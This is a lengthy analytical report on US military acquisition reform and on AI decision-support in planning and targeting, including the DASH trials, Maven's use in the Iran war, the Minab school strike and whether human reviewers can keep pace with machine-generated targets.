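Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's reforms of November 2025 replaced JCIDS, the joint review of what each service wanted to buy, with two new bodies and a reserve fund, which The Cipher Brief lists in a set of interviews from that month. One body is a board that matches priorities to money, the other tries out ideas with companies before anyone writes a detailed specification, and the fund helps move promising prototypes into production.

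This could remove much of the wait that critics complained about. But JCIDS also gave the services a place to settle questions such as whether an Army radio would work with a Navy ship, and somebody still has to settle them. Steckler calls the old process slow but clarifying. He warns that without minimum standards, companies may not know what to build and officials may not know what to buy.

Two retired generals who wanted change gave The Cipher Brief similar warnings. Michael Groen, who led the Pentagon's AI work, said a department without an acquisition process would have to invent one, because common standards depend on it. Philip Breedlove, formerly NATO's top commander, would keep parts of JCIDS. He objected most to officials who can hold up a programme without having to answer for the delay.

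### Buying what companies already sell

Hegseth also told officials to look first for a commercial product they can buy as it is, then for one they can modify, and to commission something new only if neither will do. An executive order of April 2025 directed the Pentagon to favour "other transactions", flexible contracts that Congress has exempted from most procurement rules. These can save months of negotiation, and buying an existing product saves years of development. But the government often gets less information about a supplier's costs, and losing bidders have fewer ways to challenge an award.

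The reformers would accept an "85% solution" and improve it once troops have it. Groen asked what 85 per cent of a truck would be. The answer depends on which part is missing. A drone without a night camera still works by day, but one that cannot resist jamming may not work at all. Small shortfalls also multiply. If each of the six steps in a kill chain succeeds 85 per cent of the time, the whole chain succeeds only 38 per cent of the time (0.85⁶ ≈ 0.38).

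Breedlove would decide case by case how much risk to accept. He sees little reason to spend two years testing a Ukrainian drone that will fly into Russia, where a failure is unlikely to hurt friendly troops. But he said "we have messed it up" if the government takes more risk in buying and a soldier dies as a result.

One early result supports open competition. The Pentagon's Drone Dominance contest offers more than $1 billion in contracts. In its first phase, a Ukrainian company working with a British partner scored 99.3 out of 100, which according to Steckler was more than ten points ahead of the runner-up. He also notes that many drones on the Pentagon's approved list contain Chinese motors, batteries or controllers. Buying off the shelf also brings in the commercial supply chain, so checking where parts come from becomes more important.

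### Approving software once

Kane and Chaudhry write that getting a single authority to operate can take 12 to 18 months, a pace meant for systems that rarely change. Assessors examine one fixed version of the software, and when an AI model changes every few months, that version is often out of date before they finish the paperwork.

The Pentagon wants to replace this with continuous authorisation, in which security staff monitor software while it runs, and with reciprocity, in which one office accepts another's approval. Congress has written both into law. But in a mid-2026 survey of Pentagon decision-makers, cited by Kane and Chaudhry, nobody reported getting approval in under six months, and offices often still redid the whole review under reciprocity.

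Repeating a review of the same software on a similar network adds little protection, so accepting the earlier result loses little. Continuous monitoring is harder to judge because it lets software in sooner but relies on staff to notice problems afterwards. Neither method tests whether the software does its job, so a target-recognition model that is safe for the network can still wrongly classify a school bus as a missile launcher.

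### One executive for a whole portfolio

Portfolio acquisition executives now manage groups of related systems, replacing offices that each ran a few programmes. They can accept lower performance to deliver sooner, or move money between projects. In DefenseScoop's *Defense industry shifts procurement model to speed drone deployment* (2026), a Navy official said the new flexibility lets engineers bypass five-year planning cycles. This describes what the executives may do, not yet a measured time saving.

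Steckler points out that one office now handles contracting, airworthiness and cybersecurity, which several teams used to handle. An engineer who doubts that an aircraft is safe may find it harder to object when the objection would delay the boss's delivery date. Central control does not guarantee speed either. A single office has run the F-35 fighter programme for three services since 2001, and Steckler counts more than a decade of delays and $250 billion in cost growth.

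The reorganisation also requires time and experienced people. Steve Blank, a Stanford professor who admired the plan, told The Cipher Brief that he expected six months to a year of "chaos and confusion". The Pentagon lost about 8 per cent of its civilian staff in 2025, and most of the programmes that GAO surveyed in 2026 reported workforce problems and said they were not refilling posts.

### Code written with AI

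A Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 encourages software teams to use AI for writing and testing code. This saves programmers time and, on paper, weakens no check. Teams must treat AI-generated code as "unverified input" and put it through the same reviews and security tests as handwritten code, according to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026). A person must approve any AI-generated change that affects safety or security. Teams must also record which models and versions they used, which would help investigators if one model had put the same fault into many programs.

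AI can increase the amount of code without increasing the number of reviewers. Suppose a reviewer has ten hours a week for 1,000 new lines, or 36 seconds a line. If AI raises the output to 5,000 lines, that falls to about seven seconds. The team would still be following the instruction, but the review would catch less. Automated tests could make up some of the difference, provided somebody checks that they cover the right faults.

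### The counter-drone memo

Defending a base against drones can require permission to use radio frequencies, safety reviews of the weapons and security approval for the software. Hegseth tried to speed up all three in a memo dated 28 September 2026 and released on 2 October. He told the approving offices to treat delay as an operational risk, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*. A single approval process should cut software authorisation from months to days or weeks, but only for systems that have already passed testing. The department's chief information officer had 30 days to review how frequency requests are handled and recommend ways to speed up approval.

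The memo also makes Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the Pentagon's counter-drone work, responsible for keeping shared technical data, hazard assessments and approved safety measures. A base in Texas could then save time without skipping the safety check by using a study from Virginia and examining only what differs, such as a nearby airport.

Hegseth issued a corrected copy, dated 5 November, of the counter-drone guidance. Officials must record every delay or refusal as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force, according to *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). The reported corrections were narrower, removing references to a deputy general counsel for certain specially managed programmes and sending completed legal reviews through the task force's own legal adviser.

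Recording refusals is useful because it shows the risks of caution, which fall on a base commander who cannot stop a drone rather than on a distant frequency manager. But a refusal may also have stopped a jammer from disrupting an ambulance service's radios. To judge the approvers fairly, the task force would need to record harmful approvals as well.

### Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a more ambitious change, an Autonomous Warfare Command with "service-like authorities". The Army, Navy and other American services normally buy equipment and train people, while separate combatant commands run operations. Special Operations Command is a partial exception, with its own budget and power to buy equipment. The new command would get similar powers for drones and robots. In his speech, Hegseth said it would "fuse procurement with operations at scale" (Vincent,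 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*).

The aim is to have soldiers, engineers and companies work closely enough to change equipment quickly, much as Ukraine does. A drone pilot's complaint would no longer have to go through a service's requirements, budget and contracting offices. This arrangement could weaken independent judgement, because the commander who chose a drone would also command many of the people best placed to say that it doesn't work. One remedy would be to use testers from outside the command.

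Congress has to authorise the command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November in which Project Agincourt, the team setting up the command, plans to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. The team was to discuss the necessary powers with Congress by 31 December and send President Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January. If Congress passes no law, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" under the memo. He could probably start a headquarters that way, but he cannot delegate powers or money that Congress has not given him. Initial capability will mean only that the headquarters can begin its work, which may be well before it delivers any drones.

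It would be the latest of several organisations to take on the job. Replicator was followed by the counter-drone task force. Then, in June 2026, Hegseth ordered the creation of a portfolio manager for unmanned systems who reports directly to the Pentagon's leadership (Williams 2026, *Under new management*).

### What happened to Replicator

Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, announced the Replicator initiative on 28 August 2023. Its goal was to field "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, mainly to offset China's larger numbers of ships and missiles. By the deadline in August 2025 the Pentagon had fielded only hundreds, according to a former official cited in the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026). Several current and former officials gave DefenseScoop (2025) a similar figure. The Washington Times (2025) reported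 that the exact number is classified.

*Move Fast and Scale* (2026) was written by Hicks, who ran the initiative, and Aaron Sherman, who was her speechwriter. They have an interest in defending the initiative, but they admit they cannot say whether it met its goal. They cite a former military official who said that when he left in June 2025, hundreds of systems had arrived and thousands more were on contract, so the Pentagon may have passed its target later.

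Replicator's first systems reached troops in about nine months, very fast by Pentagon standards. Producing them in quantity was harder. The programme had no budget line of its own at first, and Congress did not include money for it in the annual defence bill until March 2024, almost seven months into its 24-month schedule. Two officials involved told Steckler that the services insisted on their existing contract arrangements, and that a committee of officers who may have lacked technical expertise chose the aircraft. For the Switchblade, a loitering munition that made up most of the early deliveries, one office handled the aircraft and another the warhead.

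The choice of drone also limited how many Replicator could buy. Its first phase had about $1 billion over two years. That would buy at most 10,000 Switchblades at roughly $100,000 each, with nothing left for boats or software. The same money would buy a million drones at the $1,000 price common in Ukraine, though few of those could cover the distances of a Pacific war.

The Switchblade had not proved itself either. Steckler says that limited early testing left it unprepared for Russian jamming in Ukraine, where it performed poorly. Replicator thus suffered from inadequate testing of its best-known weapon as well as too much process in its contracts.

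Hicks and Sherman argue that the initiative also changed how the Pentagon works. More than 30 companies had won contracts by November 2024, and three-quarters of them were not traditional defence suppliers. But secrecy makes it hard to check whether the Pentagon has changed more widely. The Congressional Research Service notes that some members of Congress struggled to get information about the programme. Without that information, they cannot easily tell a useful short cut from a bad purchase.

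### Starting fast with unfinished technology

The Pentagon's quicker route for prototypes and early fielding has a longer record. GAO found that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 had immature technology when they entered. Seven of eight such programmes still on the route have technology that needs more development. Some of the programmes GAO reviewed are reaching the end of the route without producing anything troops can use.

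The Army's costly augmented-reality headset programme has yet to deliver an operational capability after three attempts in eight years and nearly 10,000 headsets, according to GAO. A shorter approval process would not have helped, because the product was not ready.

GAO recommends that the Pentagon either require mature technology at the start or develop the immature parts separately, and the Pentagon agreed. This adds a check, but it could make the whole programme faster, because engineers would find the hard problems before the rest of the design depended on them.

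Teams can also keep old habits under a new procedure. The software route replaces a long requirements document with a short statement of needs, so that a team can respond to user feedback. O'Hearn and Smith found that some teams copied the old detailed text into the new form, while others made agreements with officials too far removed from the software's daily users.

### A fault that tests caught, and a delay that cost lives

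THAAD, an American system for shooting down ballistic missiles, shows what testing can prevent. The contract dates from 1992, and flight tests began in 1995. The interceptor missed its target six times in a row before its first hit in June 1999. Steckler writes that Lockheed, the manufacturer, told Congress that rushed development and poor quality control had caused the failures. The first THAAD system entered service in 2008, and the system now protects American and allied forces in the Middle East. Without the tests, soldiers would have received THAAD years earlier, with interceptors that did not work.

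THAAD also failed tests after software upgrades as late as 2020. A past success is therefore weak evidence that a new version will work, which is a problem for anyone who wants to replace AI models every month.

Vehicles built to survive roadside bombs are the best argument on the other side. Marines in western Iraq urgently requested them in February 2005, but Defense Secretary Robert Gates made them the department's top priority only in May 2007. Casualties in the new vehicles were about 75 per cent lower than in Humvees, according to Hicks and Sherman. On that figure, a force that suffered 40 casualties a month in Humvees would have suffered ten in the new vehicles, so every month of delay cost it 30. (The two vehicles may have faced different dangers, so the true difference could be larger or smaller.)

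After Gates intervened, the Pentagon chose proven technology, kept its requirements to a minimum and still tested the vehicles, but did so while factories were already building them. This worked because the basic design was sound and later changes were manageable. The programme also had steady support from the top and an almost unlimited budget, which its Marine Corps manager said most programmes cannot expect.

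### Fewer testers and a missed deadline

The Pentagon has cut roughly half or more of the staff of its operational test office. Steckler says the office also lost 80 per cent of its budget, and Kane and Chaudhry say it had seven days to make the staff cuts. Two former directors warned of "shiny new tools that fail when it matters most".

A RAND study cited by Steckler puts testing at 21 per cent of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft and 15 per cent for guided weapons. Even halving it would save only about 8 to 10 per cent of those costs, before subtracting the cost of any faults that reached the troops.

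Replacement checks have been slow to arrive. Congress's 2026 defence law authorised a safe environment for testing AI, a team to evaluate it and a committee to assign responsibility for overseeing it. Kane and Chaudhry write that, as of August, the Pentagon had missed the deadlines for all three. It relied largely on test results from the companies that sell the models.

It had also missed its own July deadline for demonstrating the pace-setting AI projects and had said nothing about their progress, though some, such as GenAI.mil and Swarm Forge, were clearly active. The missed deadline suggests that waiving internal rules is not enough. A security clearance takes most of a year, so a project that needed newly hired engineers for classified work could hardly have met a six-month deadline, whichever rules the Barrier Removal Board waived.

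### Eight bottlenecks

Steckler's study of autonomous drones puts procurement in proportion. He sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight groups, and faster buying rules would directly remove only a few of them:

| Bottleneck | Example from Steckler's study | Would faster buying rules help? |
|---|---|---|
| **Technical problems** | The best object-detection models for small onboard computers perform about 30 per cent worse than laboratory versions | Very little |
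| **Cultural inertia** | Even in Ukraine, senior leaders at first resisted cheap, pilot-steered drones | Very little |
| **Bureaucratic processes** | Two offices shared responsibility for the Switchblade | Yes |
| **Political obstacles** | Congress has repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an old surveillance drone | Only if Congress agrees |
| **Industrial challenges** | American drone makers depend on China for batteries and rare earths | Partly, through steady orders |
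| **Testing and evaluation** | A Navy drone helicopter flew within about a year of its contract, then needed six more years of development and tests | Partly |
| **Integration** | Replicator's drones arrived without new guidance on how units should use them | Very little |
| **Human oversight** | Pilots reported waiting from five minutes to an hour for permission to fire, depending on the war | No |

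The right-hand column is a judgement that goes beyond Steckler's ratings, and it would be different for office software, which needs no factory or launch crew. Software still has to work and fit in with older systems, and its users still have to trust it. Early milestones can also mislead, as the Navy's drone helicopter shows. After accidents and several years of upgrades, the Navy decided in 2024 to get rid of it.

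### Britain, NATO and the European Union

European governments have set similar targets. British ministers want to cut the average wait for a major contract from about six years to two. Britain's Strategic Defence Review of 2025 proposed two years for large platforms, one year for upgrades and three months for commercial technology. Separate targets make sense because a submarine and a software update need different amounts of scrutiny. The British figures cover only the time up to the contract, so the six years cannot be compared with the American twelve, which run to the first usable delivery.

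Signing the contract sooner would not have fixed the problems with Ajax, a British armoured vehicle. The government ordered 589 of the vehicles in 2014. The army paused trials in 2020 and 2021 because noise and vibration were harming crews. Ministers declared the vehicle ready in November 2025, but the army stopped using it within weeks, after about 30 soldiers fell ill on an exercise.

NATO's Rapid Adoption Action Plan, which allied leaders endorsed in June 2025, aims to bring new technology into use within 24 months. It encourages governments to accept more risk in buying and to share test results. NATO buys little of the alliance's equipment, so the plan depends on members changing their own rules. Sharing results could save a small country from repeating a larger ally's tests, provided both would use the system in similar conditions.

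The European Union can change some of those rules. In June 2025 the European Commission proposed a 60-day limit for permits on defence projects, such as new factories. This would shorten a wait that delays even a perfect design. The Commission also proposed applying EU procurement rules only to defence purchases above €900,000, about double the earlier threshold. However, a €150 billion EU loan scheme for defence generally limits parts from outside Europe to 35 per cent of a product's cost. That limit is meant to protect Europe's supplies, but it adds paperwork and may rule out the quickest purchase.

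### Which delays do useful work

A delay is probably useful if someone learns about the product during it, or if a decision-maker could still stop a bad purchase. By that standard, a second security review of unchanged software on a similar network is mostly waste, and so are months in a queue and divided responsibility for one small drone. The Pentagon could remove these delays and lose little protection. The counter-drone memo's shared hazard assessments are a good model because one careful study can serve many bases.

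Realistic trials, checks on whether technology is mature, common standards and independent evaluation of an AI model's errors all guard against problems, but they can still take less time. Testers can start earlier, work while production begins if the basic design is proven, and repeat only the tests that an update might affect. This takes skilled staff, so cutting the test office makes it harder to speed up safely.

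The wait for money is harder to classify, because it delayed Replicator by almost seven months, but Congress's control of spending is one of the few outside checks on a secret programme. If Congress approved a modest fund in advance and required a report on purchases, it would keep most of that control and the Pentagon could start sooner.

Faster buying without much loss of protection therefore looks possible for software updates and products that already work. The evidence is weaker for new weapons. GAO's findings on the quick route suggest that starting early with unfinished technology often leads to late delivery.

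## What AI has done to the speed of planning and targeting

American headquarters already use software that plans strikes and ranks targets, so there is some evidence of how it affects the speed of decisions. Some of that evidence comes from trials in which the US Air Force timed people and software on military planning problems. The rest comes from the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026, in which American forces say they struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days.

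### Software against staff

The Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) trials concern battle management, which means deciding what aircraft and weapons to send where as a fight develops. Programmers have about two weeks to build their tools. For the second trial, in mid-2025, they first watched crews work without machine help, according to MeriTalk.

The Air Force said that software in the first trial made planning seven times faster, with no more mistakes than people. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that in the second trial, staff took about 16 minutes to draw up three plans for striking a set of targets, while software drew up ten in about eight seconds. That is about 400 times as many plans per minute. But Major General Robert Claude, who works on the programme, said that some of the software's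 plans would not have worked. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather, and an officer needs more expertise to catch such errors than to reject an absurd plan.

The U.S. Air Force's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, says the software was as accurate as people. Claude could still be right, because people's plans may fail just as often. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. In one case, 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid, and the Air Force thought that a single adjustment would have raised the figure above 90 per cent. At the 70 per cent rate, 1,800 of 6,000 solutions would be faulty, and an expert checking one a minute would need 100 hours to check them all. A commander needs only one good plan per problem,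 so the benefit depends on how well the software or the staff can pick it out, which the published figures do not measure.

In the third trial, in September 2025, seven teams tested tools with American, Canadian and British operators. The software produced plans in under a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were workable, according to the Air Force's account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026). People took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans were workable.

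Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, to people who mostly knew air operations. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, and people forgot or misremembered parts of them under pressure. They worked with unclassified substitutes for their usual data because security approval for new software on the real networks might have taken months.

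The makers of the best tool had also reformatted every spreadsheet and reworded the written guidance so that the software could use it, and the one-minute figure presumably leaves out that work. The trial therefore compared the best of several tools, using carefully prepared data, with typical people in an unfamiliar situation. Neither Henley nor Ohlund gave the other tools' scores or the number of plans behind the percentages. A more useful test would compare people with the software to people without it. One participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the output as "about 80% solutions" that gave the crew a good start.

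Ohlund said none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that drawing up options is only one of 13 steps towards a plan units can carry out. If each step took 19 minutes, the whole process would take a little over four hours, and cutting one step to a minute would shorten it by 7 per cent. The Air Force hopes to build software for the other 12 steps too.

The latest DASH trial, which ended by September 2026, put a Space Force member in charge of a mixed crew and ran rival companies' tools inside government-owned software. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) gives no times or success rates for the trial. AI models have improved greatly since the 2025 trials, so today's tools may do better than the 2025 figures suggest.

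### What Maven does

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts review drone video. Special operations troops in Somalia at first found its software useless, according to a book review in Lawfare. During one raid, the software detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed, though more than half of its detections at the time were wrong.

The current product, Palantir's Maven Smart System, does much more. According to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026), it combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. It can then suggest which unit should strike a target, from what direction and with which weapon. An officer who once had to consult eight or nine systems can do all this on one screen. The user chooses an aircraft or other weapon, orders the strike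 and watches the result, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Because a person gives the order, the system is a decision-support tool, not an autonomous weapon.

Palantir's documentation lists computer vision, which finds objects in images, separately from generative AI, which includes a large language model that reads and writes text. Anthropic's Claude became that model in late 2024, but the Pentagon has since moved to replace it after a dispute with the company. Klare writes that commanders could use the combined system to list targets by type, such as missile batteries or senior officers, and rank them by importance. He adds that after a strike, the system could review the damage reports and draw up a new list within minutes. Air Force Times reports that Claude also drafted a legal justification for each strike.

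Outsiders cannot confirm how much of this Claude did in Iran. Anthropic's chief executive told Bloomberg that he didn't know whether or how the military had used the model to select targets, according to Amnesty International USA. It is clear, though, that staff used AI heavily during the campaign. Pentagon users got through 20 billion tokens a day, as officials said in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. (Tokens are the fragments of words that language models read and write.)

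Every American combatant command now uses Maven. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg decided in March 2026 to make it a "program of record". That gives it a stable place in the budget, which Replicator lacked at first. By then, Maven had already spread through the military, which was using it to fight a war.

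### Targets proposed, approved and struck

Reports on the Iran campaign often confuse the number of targets that software proposed with the numbers that officers approved and that forces struck. Kane and Chaudhry, citing The Washington Post, write that Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, used Claude through Maven to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Air Force Times, citing the same newspaper, reports that the software generated hundreds of coordinates and that American forces hit more than 1,000 targets. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, also describes hundreds of recommendations. Most likely, 1,000 is the number of targets struck, and software proposed only some of them. Staff had probably prepared many of the others before the war.

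Sources also differ on what the figure of 13,000 counts. On 8 April the White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck, while Kane and Chaudhry, citing Pentagon data, refer to 13,000 strikes. The two measures differ because a large target may need several strikes. At two strikes per target, 13,000 strikes would mean 6,500 targets.

Kane and Chaudhry take the third figure, 5,000 targets in a day, from the book *Project Maven*. The figure describes how fast the system can work, and nothing in the Iran record suggests that American forces struck that many in a day.

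| | Proposed by software | Approved by officers | Struck |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First 24 hours** | "Hundreds" (Air Force Times) or about 1,000 (Kane and Chaudhry) | No figure given | More than 1,000 |
| **First 38 days** | No figure given | No figure given | More than 13,000 targets or strikes |
| **Claimed daily capacity** | 5,000 | No figure given | Not a count of strikes |

The missing middle column matters most for judging human control. Approving 1,000 of 1,500 proposals would show that officers rejected some, whereas approving all 1,000 of 1,000 could mean either that the proposals were excellent or that the review was a formality.

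The average over the 38 days was about 342 a day, roughly 7 per cent of the claimed capacity. The average after the first day was about a third of the first day's total. If the capacity figure is right, something other than the speed of listing targets limited the campaign. The limit could have been aircraft, missiles, crews, human approval or a shortage of targets worth striking, and faster software would not have removed any of these limits.

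Kane and Chaudhry also say that the opening tempo was more than double that of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Software can't account for all of that increase, because the forces, weapons and targets were also different. Tech Brew reports that about 20 people can now do target identification that took 2,000 analysts in 2003. That is a large saving in staff if the other analysts were only moving information around, but some of them may also have been catching mistakes.

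### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, an American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported at least 165 civilian deaths, while Iranian state media reported that at least 168 children and 14 teachers were killed.

The school shared a block with Iranian Revolutionary Guard navy buildings, which American forces could lawfully attack, according to the legal website Just Security. The school building had once been part of the military base. Central Command worked out the coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency information, two people briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN (KSL, *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*). This is the best-supported part of the explanation, because officials told several news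 organisations much the same.

The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) recounts a July CNN report in which three sources said that senior commanders, for "expediency", had bypassed repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. The warnings were reportedly built into the Pentagon's target-development platform. Commanders were rushing to provide targets for the start of the war, according to CNN's report on the website of KEYT, a California television station.

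AI's role in the error is less clear. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. But Klare, describing Central Command's preliminary assessment, writes that the school had been on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Both accounts could be true, since the software may have ranked a target whose record was already wrong. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) similarly argues that AI can amplify bad intelligence without creating it.

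Law professor Rebecca Crootof (2026) blames the institution in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*. She cites two American strikes in Afghanistan, one that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and another that killed ten civilians, seven of them children, in 2021. The American military made such mistakes before anyone connected Claude to Maven. Her examples don't settle whether faster targeting makes such mistakes more common, which would require comparing error rates.

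The evidence for haste is therefore stronger than the evidence for a fault in the AI, though most of it comes from anonymous sources. Haste was also hard to excuse, because the building could not move and the United States chose the day the war began, so staff could have rechecked the record beforehand. Commanders might argue that they needed to hit the whole naval compound at once, before its people and equipment could disperse, but that would not have prevented an earlier check.

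Speed also leaves less time to learn from a mistake. An American official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that it had hit the school (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). At 1,000 targets in 24 hours, forces strike about 42 an hour. If many records share the same fault, dozens of strikes could follow before anyone identifies the fault and stops the rest.

Some targeting experts think more automation could help. The military missed a note saying that the site was a school, according to The Decoder's summary of Los Angeles Times reporting. Software could compare each target with a public service such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. This check would take seconds and hardly slow a campaign, but it would be useless if commanders could bypass it as they reportedly bypassed the earlier warnings. The Decoder also mentions a delayed move between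 two Defense Intelligence Agency databases, so slow modernisation may have contributed to an error usually blamed on speed.

The Pentagon's findings on the Iran school strike could settle much of this. Lawmakers called for their release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The left-leaning news site Common Dreams reported in *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) that, in October, the Pentagon planned to hold the report back until after the November midterm elections. Human Rights Watch had already argued in March, in *Iran* (2026), that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, as the law of war requires.

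On 16 September the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives, held a hearing in Washington on military AI. The notice for the hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), covers decision-support systems as well as autonomous weapons. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control as AI leaves them less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The five listed witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two research organisations and a university. None represented the Pentagon, so members could not question an official about the warnings that commanders had reportedly ignored.

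### Did faster strikes bring success?

Steckler concludes that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of American airstrikes in Iran but did not change how the United States fights or bring strategic success, since the strikes did not achieve their political goal.

The system's defenders mostly make a narrower claim. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said in March that AI tools sift vast amounts of data in seconds, so that leaders can decide faster than the enemy can react. Officials cited by Klare said, in effect, that quick retargeting disabled Iranian forces and kept them from recovering. This is compatible with Steckler's judgement, because an air force can do its job well in a war whose aims bombing cannot achieve. Defenders can also argue that without Maven the campaign would have taken longer or more Americans would have died. Nobody can rerun the war without Maven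 to check this, but some of the defenders' claim is testable.

Faster targeting should matter most against targets that move. Cutting a targeting cycle from 20 minutes to ten could catch a missile launcher that drives off 15 minutes after firing, but would make almost no difference against a factory. The White House count includes 1,450 industrial targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, but these categories do not separate fixed targets from mobile ones. To support Cooper's claim, the Pentagon could publish how often it hit launchers before they moved, with and without Maven.

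The number of targets struck is a poor substitute for that evidence, partly because faster software can change what counts as a target. Israel's former military chief of staff said that an AI system could generate about 100 targets a day in Gaza, compared with about 50 per year previously, according to Tech Brew. Some of that increase may come from finding important targets that analysts used to miss, and some from listing people and buildings that would not previously have been considered worth an analyst's time.

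Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) reports that the war also revealed a need for better ways to plan operations over a 90-day period. Even with a system that supplies tomorrow's targets within minutes, a commander still has to work out what the force should be trying to achieve three months later and whether it will still have enough missiles.

### From Iran to a war between equals

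A single campaign against a much weaker state is limited evidence about a war with China. China could do far more than Iran to jam communications, blind satellites and fill the battlefield with decoys, so Maven would have less data, and of poorer quality. American aircraft would also face stronger defences over greater distances. If those problems cut the number of strikes forces could carry out, listing targets faster would be worth less than it was in Iran.

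On the other hand, an equal opponent could punish slow decisions much more severely. When two fleets are searching for each other, the first to find and hit the other may destroy many of the weapons that would have been fired back. A few minutes could then affect the outcome of a battle, which they rarely could against Iran. Fast strikes might also suit the aim of such a war better. Sinking an invasion fleet before it lands is a military task with a deadline, whereas the success of bombing a government into changing its policy depends on what that government decides.

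So neither the thousands of targets struck in Iran nor the lack of strategic success there shows how much speed would help against China. The failure in Minab is easier to apply to another war, because it seems to have come from American records and decisions rather than anything peculiar to Iran. In a total war, commanders would probably have more targets to strike and less patience for warnings about old data, so most corrections to the records would have to happen in peacetime.

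## Can people supervise decisions made at machine speed?

A warning about old data can stop a strike like the one in Minab only if somebody has time to act on it. At 1,000 targets a day, about the pace of the first day in Iran, a new target arrives every 86 seconds. One careful reviewer could not keep up with that, but a team might.

### How long each review can last

If 20 reviewers were on duty at every hour of the day, they would have 28,800 minutes between them (20 × 1,440). That is about 29 minutes per target for 1,000 targets a day, and less than six for 5,000, the daily capacity claimed for Maven. The figure of 20 reviewers is an assumption based on Tech Brew's report that about 20 people can now do target identification that once took 2,000. If those 20 were the whole team and worked eight-hour shifts, fewer than seven would be on duty at once, and the time per target would fall to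 just under ten minutes for 1,000 targets and just under two for 5,000.

Targets also arrive unevenly. If half of the day's 1,000 targets came within three hours, 20 reviewers would have about seven minutes per target.

Whether 29 minutes is enough depends on what a check involves. In a hypothetical example, a reviewer needs 33 minutes per target: one to look at the picture, two to find out how old the record is, 20 to read the intelligence and ten to look for civilians nearby. Twenty reviewers could then check about 870 targets a day, leaving about 130 unchecked if there were 1,000 a day and more than 4,100 if there were 5,000.

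A headquarters that won't let targets wait has to shorten the review of each one, and reading the intelligence is the obvious part to cut because it takes longest. Reviewers would still look at every target and sign for it, but they would miss any error that only the intelligence could reveal. Review therefore starts to fail as soon as reviewers have less time per target than a full check requires, even if they still have several minutes for each.

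### The West Point experiment

Even reviewers with enough time may accept bad advice because of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice despite good reason to follow it.

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested for both among 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of ten or seven seconds. They gave an answer, received advice except in some control rounds, and could then change their answer. The advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the researchers described the adviser as either extensively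 tested and trained or still in testing and training. They also randomly varied whether the advice was right.

The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022. Cadets changed their answers less often:

| Share of answers changed after advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
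| **From an AI algorithm** | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| **From a human analyst** | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| **From a well-tested adviser** | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| **From an adviser still in testing** | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The paper's summary statistics give higher overall rates, 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for the public, but the gap between the groups is similar. Neither group treated the algorithm significantly differently from the human. The cadets followed a well-tested adviser almost twice as often as an untested one, while the public hardly distinguished between them.

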